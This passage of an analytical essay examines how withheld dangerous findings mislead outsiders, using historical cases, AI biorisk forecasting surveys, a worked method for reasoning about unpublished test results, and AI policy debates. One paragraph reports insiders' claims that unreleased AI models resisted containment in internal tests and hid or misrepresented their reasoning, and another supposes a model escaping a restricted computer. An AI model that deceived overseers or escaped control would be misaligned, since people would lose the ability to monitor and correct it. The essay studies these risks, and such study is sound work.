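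Historians credit Flyorov with the inference but are less sure of its effects. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it isn't clear that the letter alone would have made a difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits secret reports of this kind with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, he made it a high priority only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

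At least one careful reader inferred from the lack of published results that a project existed, but spies supplied the evidence that persuaded the Soviet government and, later, the details of how to build the bomb. The secrecy misled most Soviet scientists for no more than a year or two.

If an AI developer had published its score on the same biology test for five models in a row and then left it out for the sixth, readers would have a baseline like Flyorov's. They would still need to check for an ordinary explanation, such as the developer replacing the test because every new model got full marks. If a developer had never published any biology results, readers would have nothing to compare its silence with.

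### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1994

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had developed a few years earlier with help from the National Security Agency (NSA). DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, using a secret key and a set of substitution tables. Anyone could read the tables, but IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen them.

They had designed the tables to resist an attack that outsiders didn't know about, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares each pair of results. If the cipher falls short of ideal, some differences between the results turn up more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can work out which keys would produce that pattern.

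Academics first described differential cryptanalysis in print around 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The full cipher was much harder to break, and its tables resisted the attack far better than random ones would have, which suggested that the designers had known about it.

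Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The team had built in safeguards from the beginning, so that an attacker would need more than 10^15 bytes (about a million gigabytes) of chosen messages, all encrypted under the target's key. Coppersmith had helped design the tables, and said so in a disclaimer quoted in *DES strength against attacks* (1994), a mailing list message. A designer has a reason to claim foresight, but the strength of the tables independently supports the claim. IBM learned of the attack in about 1974. The evidence about the NSA is less direct, though the writer Steven Levy reported that the agency apparently already knew about the attack.

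The unexplained tables in DES made the cipher stronger, but many outsiders suspected that they contained a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read people's messages. They had some reason for suspicion, since the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which does make a cipher weaker. But the key length was public, so critics could argue about it openly. The reasons for the tables' design were secret, and there outsiders overestimated the danger.

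At the same time, they underestimated the danger to other ciphers. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* noted that designers of later ciphers had relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. The new attack worked against several of these ciphers, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher meant as a faster alternative to DES. For about 16 years, the open literature understated what a well-informed attacker could do, and designers who didn't know about the attack could not defend against it.

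The same withheld result made one cipher look more dangerous than it was and others look safer than they were, so averaging the two errors would not have helped anyone choose a cipher.

The motive was also mixed. IBM kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, partly to preserve the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. That aim conflicted with protecting the public, some of whom were using the vulnerable ciphers.

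### Botulinum toxin "type H", 2013

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that a bacterial strain from an infant with botulism produced two nerve toxins. One was the familiar type B. In tests on mice, none of the standard antitoxins neutralised the other, and neither did a US Army antitoxin meant to cover all seven known types. Barash and Arnon concluded that this second toxin was a new type, which they called H.

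Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, so a type with no treatment would have been an alarming discovery. The researchers published the finding but withheld the toxin's gene sequence, which might have helped someone make the toxin. They planned to withhold the sequence until an effective antitoxin existed.

In 2015 Susan Maslanka of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and colleagues reported that existing type A antitoxins, including those in the combined products that doctors give to patients, completely neutralised the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. The toxin's gene resembled a hybrid of the genes for types A and F, which helps to explain why type A antitoxins worked. The public had overestimated the danger for more than a year and a half.

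The error came from Barash and Arnon's antitoxin tests, which gave a misleading result, and not from withholding the sequence. To repeat the tests, another laboratory needed the bacteria or the toxin, not just the sequence. But publishing the full sequence would have let many more scientists study the toxin's resemblance to type A and ask whether type A antitoxin might work after all. Withholding it probably delayed the correction, though nobody can say by how much.

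This case is the main historical evidence that secrecy doesn't always make a danger look smaller. The researchers announced their alarming conclusion but withheld some of the details that others could have used to challenge it. Developers who followed the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers could do the same if they published a high level of risk with little of the evidence behind it.

There is also a statistical reason to expect false alarms among withheld findings. In an invented example, one toxin in a hundred resists every antitoxin, and the standard test always detects such toxins but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Of 100 toxins tested, about three would seem untreatable, two of them wrongly. If scientists withheld details of only the toxins that seemed untreatable, they would restrict outside checks on the results that most needed them.

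Tests of AI systems can also produce false alarms, for instance when the model has seen the answers in training or the grading is faulty.

### Google's quantum circuits, 2026

Bitcoin and many other systems depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. Each user has a private key and a public key calculated from it. No ordinary computer can calculate the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one. How large it would have to be depends on the number of error-corrected qubits, which hold the data, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time.

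*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported a large reduction in both the qubits and the gates needed. One design needed at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needed at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team, mostly from Google, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in minutes, but did not publish the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for carrying it out.

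In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained why Google withheld its quantum circuits. The company had consulted the US government and wanted to avoid giving bad actors a roadmap. They added that the weakness is exceptionally hard to patch, since every affected system has to change its cryptography. But the team thought it essential to publish an estimate of the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimated them might delay the change too long. The team also worried that a claim without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on it, so they published a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits.

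### What the proof established

The circuits carry out point addition, a calculation that takes up most of the attack. Google produced its proof in four steps:

1. It published a hash of each secret circuit, which committed it to that circuit.
2. A public program used the circuit's own data to generate about 9,000 random test problems, so that Google could not simply pick easy ones.
3. The program ran the circuit on each problem, checked the answer, and counted the qubits and gates.
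4. Another piece of software produced a short mathematical proof that the program had run to the end without finding an error, and that the counts were within the stated limits.

Anyone can check the proof in the last step without learning what the circuit is. If the software works, the proof shows that Google had a circuit of the stated size that solved every test problem. A circuit that failed more often than about once in 3,000 problems would have been unlikely to pass, and the attack still works if the circuit fails occasionally.

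Readers could then work out the cost of the whole attack. It uses 28 point additions, each of which also needs 196,608 gates to look up values in a table. The smaller of Google's two circuits had at most 2.7 million gates, so the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

which is below the 90 million that Google announced. The proof did not cover the claims about physical qubits or running time. Those depend on assumptions about hardware that doesn't exist yet, and readers had to judge them in the ordinary way.

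The proof also gave only upper limits on the resources the attack needed. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out this limitation and notes that Google has not disclosed the actual figures. Google could have had an attack that needed fewer resources than the proof showed. A sound proof of this kind can therefore understate a danger but can't overstate it, at least for the quantity it measures.

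### The forged proof

Google's verification code was flawed and accepted a forged proof. About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, which described how one of the company's researchers had forged a proof of a better result than Google's. The proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

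The forgery used two flaws in the program that tested the circuits. First, the program didn't check that each instruction had a valid type. An instruction with a carefully chosen invalid type number still ran but skipped the code that counted Toffoli gates. The forged circuit actually used almost six million of these gates. Second, the program didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. By making them the same, the researcher could erase a qubit, which the rules of quantum computing don't allow, and save a lot of space.

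Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 15 April. The flaws did not affect their scientific claims. But for about two weeks, readers could not have used the published proof to tell a real breakthrough from a fake one, so anyone who believed the result was still relying on Google's reputation. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from experts in the subject to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than eliminating the need for it. The researcher found the flaws only because Google had published the testing program with thorough instructions, which is a reason to keep checking software open even when the result is secret.

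### How long the secret lasted

Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), from a French research institute, then gave a full design with code. The design needed about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates.

More than a hundred people, many using AI agents, then entered an open contest to improve on these results. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was half Google's figure. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's. A version adapted to the full attack was about a third below Google's figure, though the two teams counted resources differently. Justin Drake co-wrote both papers.

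Craig Gidney, another author of the Google paper, decided that the experiment had failed. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that the team never expected the secret to last the year. Four months before publishing the proof, the team had described a more compact way to multiply, the step that uses the most resources in point addition, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and worked out the rest.

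Gidney thinks such secrets would not last long even without that clue. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to a small field, and Google's paper led directly to the contest. Just knowing that a solution exists can help someone find it. Criminals can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney calls the benefits of the approach negligible and concludes that "we should just publish openly."

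Google's stated reasons depended on secrecy giving systems time to change their cryptography. Google's own deadline for that change is 2029, so two months of secrecy was of little use. But no existing quantum computer could have run the circuits, so publishing them in March wouldn't have enabled an attack that spring.

Withholding the circuits also did little to distort the public's view of the danger, because Google published the size of its result. Most of the distortion came earlier. Gidney found the improvement, which cut the resources needed for the attack about tenfold, roughly a year before writing about it in June 2026. For some ten months, the best published estimates of those resources were therefore much higher than Google knew to be necessary. The delay came partly from the usual slowness of writing up results and partly from a debate about whether to publish.

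Gidney's conclusion may not hold for every field. Anyone with a computer could test a new circuit in the contest, so people could try thousands of ideas quickly. Someone trying to rediscover a dangerous biological result would need a laboratory, materials and months of work. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, perhaps because few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s and nobody had announced that there was anything to find.

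### Using such proofs for AI

A zero-knowledge proof could show how large some AI results are without revealing the method. For a software flaw, a developer could write a public program that runs a secret attack against a copy of the software and reports whether the attack took control. A proof that the program reported success would show that the flaw is real, which Anthropic's hash commitments can't do. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers had already suggested using the proofs this way, but had mostly demonstrated it on flaws that were already public.

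The method suits results that a computer can check in full. It could not prove the outcome of a laboratory trial, because no program can confirm that 153 people took part or that half of them had no access to AI. For such trials, outsiders would still have to rely on an independent institute that had seen the evidence. Proving that one attack succeeded would also not show how many attacks the developer had tried.

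### Why four remembered cases are a poor sample

| Case | What outsiders believed | Direction of the error | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | German scientists: carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Leading Soviet scientists: a uranium weapon isn't practicable | Underestimated what was possible | At least three years in Germany, a year or two in the Soviet Union |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Newer ciphers are sound, but the tables in DES may hide a weakness | Underestimated the danger to other ciphers, overestimated it for the DES tables | About 16 years |
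| Botulinum toxin "type H" | No antitoxin works | Overestimated | More than a year and a half |
| Google's quantum circuits | The attack costs about ten times as much as it does | Underestimated | About ten months |

Withholding hid a real danger in three of these four cases, but we can't infer a general rate from them. We know about all four because the secret came out, and the list leaves out any finding that is still secret, however dangerous it is.

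The same problem makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose laboratories withheld 20 findings in 2016. Ten came out after two years, and the other ten will stay secret for 30. A historian who studied the known cases in 2026 would calculate that findings stay secret for two years on average, but the average for all 20 is 16 years.

The cases people remember also tend to be dramatic. People write books about the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone would write one about a result that a cautious laboratory withheld for a year and then found to be wrong. If most withheld findings are false alarms like this, the remembered cases make secrecy look more misleading than it usually is. The toxin case attracted attention largely because withholding a gene sequence was so unusual. Similar mistakes in fields where secrecy is routine might never become known outside the laboratory.

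Even famous cases can be remembered wrongly. The story of Bothe's blunder survived for decades, partly because Heisenberg and his circle had reasons to tell it. Park and colleagues could challenge it because an American mission had saved 394 of the German programme's reports after the war, including dull and conflicting ones. With such an archive, historians can study what a programme withheld without relying on the episodes people chose to retell. No comparable archive of withheld AI findings is open to outsiders.

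## Forecasting studies: how well outsiders judge an incomplete record

Researchers can test how well outsiders judge an incomplete record by giving people partial evidence, recording their judgments and comparing those with the truth. This gives a cleaner answer than reconstructing past beliefs from letters, reports and memoirs, as historians must. Economists have run such tests in the laboratory using numbers on a screen, and forecasting researchers have done something similar with real questions about AI and biology.

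### Forgetting what isn't on the screen

The unravelling argument holds only if readers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game to test whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so those who kept quiet mostly did so because they rightly expected it to work. Receivers were too trusting of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a silent developer knew.

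Receivers in that game had to guess at another person's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that difficulty by having a computer withhold information according to a rule everyone knew. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess and hid most or all of the others. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

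In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The median participant answered 120. In a control group, the screen showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110. People could do the sum when they could see all six numbers.

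Selection neglect is the mistake of treating the evidence one sees as all the evidence, or as a fair sample of it. Enke scored it from 0, for an answer that fully corrected for the hidden numbers, to 1, for an average of the visible ones. Across eight rounds, the 74 people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. Few people consistently made a partial correction. Among participants who followed a stable approach, 87 percent either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers.

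Most people who made this mistake seem never to have thought about the hidden numbers. They made it even when the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so the difficulty of reasoning about selection can't be the whole explanation. They did better when the visible numbers were easier to average, for example four 130s instead of 150, 104, 148 and 114, even though every hidden number was a 70 in both versions. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no noticeable difference, a less encouraging result than Jin and colleagues found.

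Readers of a long model report are probably in a worse position than Enke's participants, because they have many more figures to take in and don't know the rule used to select them. But they have more time, since participants averaged less than a minute per task, and an official can ask a colleague for help. The experiment can't show how large the error would be in a ministry, but it suggests that a list of what is missing would help more than general advice to be sceptical.

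### The virology forecast

Forecasting researchers have asked experts to predict AI's performance on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting. The scientists who provided the human baseline averaged only about 22 percent, even though, as Anthropic points out, they answered questions within their own speciality.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how the risk in 2028 would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a new ability.

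| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No scenario specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts surveyed thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The experts had underestimated AI on a measure they linked to a fivefold increase in risk.

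The survey doesn't quite support the headline of TIME's July 2025 report on it, which said that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Suppose an expert thinks AI will pass the test in the 2030s, and a surveyor asks them to imagine that it passes in early 2026. The expert has to imagine that AI is advancing much faster than expected in every respect, and might raise their risk estimate for that reason. The 1.5 percent therefore measures how alarmed experts expected to be, and only indirectly how much danger a good score on a virology test adds.

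The two figures also imply that the experts considered the scenario unlikely. An expert's overall estimate should be an average of the risk with and without the new ability, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who gives 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the ability can therefore think the scenario is no more than 20 percent likely, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. This is consistent with most respondents' expectation that the scenario would happen after 2030.

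### What the forecasters could have known

The dates only partly support reading this as a case where experts underestimated a danger while somebody held unpublished evidence of it. People worried about secrecy have been looking for such a case.

According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Respondents didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who co-wrote the study, was testing AI systems for the ability they were forecasting. SecureBio announced in April that leading models outperformed virologists with doctorates. AI Frontiers published a commentary on the result, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), on 22 April.

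The comparison with a top team that the experts had to forecast probably hadn't been run at the time of the survey. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the comparison in response to the experts' answers. OpenAI also didn't release o3 until April. Nobody could have published o3's victory over the team in January, because the two hadn't yet competed.

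Some relevant evidence could have existed by then, because OpenAI's earlier model o1 was already on sale. It later scored 35 percent on SecureBio's harder version of the test, well above the average virologist. If respondents had known that, many would surely have expected AI to match a top team sooner. They probably couldn't have found out for themselves, since OpenAI describes the SecureBio questions it uses as "fully held-out", meaning nobody had put them where a model might learn the answers.

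The forecasters lacked a result that would have helped them, but there is no sign that anyone suppressed it as hazardous. The researchers were still doing the work and announced the main finding about two months after the survey closed. Later reports don't suggest a policy of hiding such scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave scores on 350 of SecureBio's questions and noted that every model tested had beaten the average human baseline, which was 40 percent on that version.

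The forecasters also had some warning from published results. According to the study's abstract, AI's performance on several biology tests had already prompted concern. Respondents who knew of those results and still expected AI not to cross the threshold until after 2030 mainly misjudged how fast AI was improving, and withheld findings would not be needed to explain that error.

### The laboratory forecast

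A second survey by the same institute produced a surprise in the opposite direction. During its eight-week laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, Active Site asked the institute to collect predictions of the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks.

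| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be partly luck.

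The virologists' forecasts were so inaccurate mainly because they overestimated beginners in general. Their median forecasts for beginners with and without AI differed by 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for the full sample and 8 for the superforecasters. All three groups expected AI to help, but it didn't on the trial's main measure.

Before the results came out, the median respondent put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. This time, a large outbreak meant one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

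Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

Respondents' estimates also converged, with the middle half covering a notably narrower range in the second survey. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and people often move towards a group's view once they know it. Parry and colleagues credit both kinds of information, and the study can't separate their effects. The narrower range is an improvement only if it has narrowed around the right answer, and nobody will know that in 2028 either, because a year without an epidemic is likely whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 1 percent.

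### Two surprises in opposite directions

In the first survey, experts underestimated AI's ability to answer virology questions, but in the second they overestimated how much it would help beginners do laboratory work. Both were measures of whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic, so outsiders were neither consistently complacent nor consistently alarmist about that risk.

The new evidence was worse than outsiders expected in one survey and milder in the other. If withholding dangerous results were the main reason for their errors, new evidence should usually be worse than they expected. Two surveys are too few to establish a pattern, though, and neither forecast was wrong because someone had hidden the answer. The Active Site trial hadn't finished when respondents were asked to predict its results.

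The second error may have been partly a reaction to the first. The virology result had been public for months when the institute asked about the laboratory trial. People who had just learned that AI could outscore experts on a written test might reasonably have expected it to help with laboratory work too. They were probably wrong because AI gave beginners knowledge much more readily than practical skill.

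The two surveys also cast doubt on people's predictions of their own reactions. In the first, the median expert expected to put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team on the virology test. AI did so about a year earlier than in the scenario, yet the median in the second survey was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, with more non-specialist forecasters in the second, and some respondents may not have heard the news or may have thought that safeguards had improved. Still, the second question covered more kinds of outbreak than the first, which should have raised the estimate.

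Publication changed some opinions, so it matters which trials get published. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and a different result. If 5 percent succeeded with the internet alone and 25 percent with AI, the median respondent would put the risk at 0.7 percent, up from 0.3 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3 percent.

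Suppose several groups run such trials and withhold any in which AI raises the success rate fivefold. Forecasters would see only the trials that lower their estimates. If they ignored the missing trials, as Enke's participants ignored the information missing from their screens, each new publication would make them slightly more confident that the risk was small and bring their estimates closer together, regardless of what the withheld trials found.

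The respondents did expect AI to improve. Their median forecast for people with AI was 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These increases are modest, and forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, so the next result could easily be higher than forecast rather than lower.

### What insiders believe

People inside AI companies have seen evidence that outsiders who answer surveys have not. If insiders are much more worried than outsiders, that might be because of what the public record leaves out.

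*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

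OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Public evidence supports part of this account. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders know that at least one internal model was far ahead in mathematics. The claims about control are harder to assess. "Many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them, and two dozen sources aren't enough to tell which. Journalism is also subject to publication bias, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones do, and an article about employees who think everything is fine would be unlikely to run.

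The gap may be real even if companies haven't withheld any findings as hazardous. Outsiders can't test a model before its release, so until then they would know less than the company even if it published every safety result on release day. The fears Mills reports are also mostly about losing control of AI systems, so they don't help much in deciding whether the biological risk is closer to 0.2 or 1.5 percent.

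### How secrecy can frighten the people who keep it

Insiders could also be too worried, and secrecy itself might be the cause. Some people who work on AI safety have argued that a norm of hiding dangerous ideas leads people to overrate the ideas they keep secret.

When a researcher thinks of a technique that might make AI much more powerful and keeps it secret, nobody else can point out its flaws, even though most such ideas don't work. The researcher has little reason to search the literature for something they don't intend to pursue, so they may not find out that someone published it years ago. Testing the idea would also feel dangerous. Having a secret too powerful to share is flattering, and nobody can show that the claim was exaggerated. At least one critic who was later told several of these secrets found that they had been in print for years, with mixed evidence that they worked.

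This is a good argument about untested ideas, but it is much weaker when applied to the employees Mills describes, who are reporting on tests of real models. If a model escapes from a restricted computer during a test, the staff have real-world evidence, which the researcher with the secret technique lacks, and dozens of colleagues can check the records. They might still be wrong about what happened, because a test can be badly designed and people who share an office and a set of worries can all misread it in the same way.

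Biosecurity is closer to the untested case, because people can't safely try out an attack. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have complained about how secrecy affects their own biosecurity work. Senior people disagree about what is safe to discuss, and explaining why a topic is off limits can give away the danger. Newcomers therefore learn to defer, and they repeat a short list of approved projects without having heard the arguments for them. Outsiders who ask for the reasoning don't receive it. One broadly sympathetic professor couldn't see how the group expected to solve a problem whose nature it couldn't discuss.

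Withholding details makes it harder for funders to judge a proposal. For example, supplying powered respirators to 1 percent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a very unusual pathogen is and how it would spread, the details advocates are most reluctant to give.

A grant-maker who replied to the complaint thought that information hazards were only one of many reasons for the reticence, along with the time it takes to write things up, relationships with donors and worries about publicity. These other obstacles looked easier to remove.

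Deference also makes a survey of experts less informative than it appears. Suppose 30 biosecurity experts estimate a risk, but 20 of them copied their figure from the same two senior colleagues, who are also on the panel. The survey then has at most ten independent opinions (the two seniors' and eight others), and the median will be close to whatever the seniors think. The juniors are passing on useful information if the seniors have seen alarming evidence that they can't share, but if the seniors are relying on an untested idea that wouldn't work, 22 of the 30 estimates repeat the same mistake.

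Researchers could measure how much private knowledge improves insiders' forecasts by asking insiders and outsiders to predict the same events, as long as the outcomes will become public. They might ask how many serious incidents a company will disclose in the next year, or what an independent laboratory trial will find. If insiders consistently did better, outsiders would have reason to trust their judgment on questions that can't be settled in public. The virologists' poor forecasts of the Active Site trial suggest that insiders might not do better, although the virologists had expert knowledge rather than secret evidence.

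### A procedure for outside forecasters

An outside forecaster can take the missing results into account, even without being able to recover them. The four-step method below uses the probability rules for silence set out earlier. All the numbers are invented.

A developer has released a new model, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that it would give beginners serious help with a biological weapon. The forecaster starts at 10 percent, based on earlier models.

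Before reading the model report, the forecaster lists the tests that should exist, since Enke's participants did better when they were reminded of what they couldn't see. Good sources for the list are the developer's safety policy, its previous reports and the tests that its competitors run. For each test, the forecaster estimates how likely the developer is to have run it, and how often the test would give an alarming result for a dangerous model and for a safe one.

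| Test | Chance it was run | Alarming result if the model is dangerous | Alarming result if it is safe | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written virology test | 100% | 95% | 60% | An alarming score |
| Planning trial with people | 80% | 80% | 10% | Nothing |
| Laboratory trial with beginners | 10% | 70% | 5% | Nothing |

The forecaster estimates how likely the developer is to publish each outcome, guessing here that it publishes 30 percent of alarming results from trials with people and 70 percent of reassuring ones. A developer's history is the best guide. Anthropic has published alarming results from planning trials, which would justify a figure above 30 percent. A vague statement such as "high risk" counts as a published alarming result, even without details.

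Both published and missing results are evidence about whether a model is dangerous. On the written test, dangerous models get an alarming score 95 percent of the time and safe ones 60 percent, so an alarming score multiplies the odds of danger by 95/60, or about 1.6. The probability of publication doesn't affect this figure, provided the developer is equally willing to publish an alarming score whether the model is dangerous or safe.

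To interpret the missing planning trial, we can imagine 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones. Developers run the trial on 80 of each. The dangerous models produce 64 alarming results and 16 reassuring ones, of which developers publish about 19 and 11. That leaves 70 of the 100 dangerous models with no published trial. The safe models produce 8 alarming results and 72 reassuring ones, of which developers publish about 2 and 50, leaving about 47 models with no published trial. The trial is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be missing from the public record if the model is dangerous.

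The same calculation for the laboratory trial gives 1.03. Hardly any developer runs one, so its absence means almost nothing.

The starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by all three ratios gives odds of about 0.27 to 1, or a probability of 21 percent. A forecaster who used the written score but forgot about the missing trials would have estimated 15 percent.

**Report the range.** The publication probabilities are guesses, so the forecaster repeats the calculation with other plausible values.

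| Assumption about the trials with people | Alarming results published | Reassuring results published | Chance the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mostly drops dull results | 60% | 20% | 11% |
| Middle case | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Developer withholds nearly all alarming results | 5% | 90% | 31% |

In the first row, the missing trials are slightly reassuring, because that kind of developer would probably have published an alarming result. The forecaster should report "11 to 31 percent" and explain that where the estimate falls in that range depends on what the developer tends to leave out. People who disagree about the danger can then see whether they disagree about the model or about the developer's habits.

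The starting estimate needs a range too. If reasonable people would start anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, the final range runs from about 6 to 50 percent. That is wide, but a narrower range would hide a disagreement that the evidence hasn't settled. The calculation also assumes that errors in the tests are independent and that the developer decides separately whether to publish each result.

The forecaster can also use the list to decide what to ask. If the developer confirms that it never ran the planning trial, the middle estimate falls from 21 to 15 percent. If it confirms that it ran the trial but won't discuss the result, the estimate rises to 25 percent. Confirming whether the trial took place would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

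Forecasters can check some of their guesses by writing down, before each release, how likely each result is to be published within a year and whether they expect it to be alarming, then comparing these forecasts with what appears. This tests their calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. They will find out fairly quickly if they have misjudged how often developers publish reassuring results on tests that every developer runs. They will learn much less about alarming results, because a developer that withholds all of them will continue to look the same as one that never had any.

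## Policy: deciding when the alarming evidence may be secret

A legislature has to either pass a law or not, even when a forecaster would answer with a range like "11 to 31 percent". Lawmakers who wait for better evidence of AI risk depend partly on the companies they might regulate, because those companies do much of the testing and choose what to publish.

### How much evidence a law should need

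In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had already objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued the same year that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three and reply that setting the standard too high makes the evidence harder to get.

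There is a good case for the high standard. A legislature that guesses wrong may require safeguards that don't work, and these are hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them. Experts' fears can also be wrong, as the forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial were. Some supporters of the standard want to know the marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what a criminal could already do with older tools such as a search engine. Banning a model that adds nothing would deprive people of its uses without making them safer. Lawmakers who didn't ask for evidence would base policy on the most frightening story they heard.

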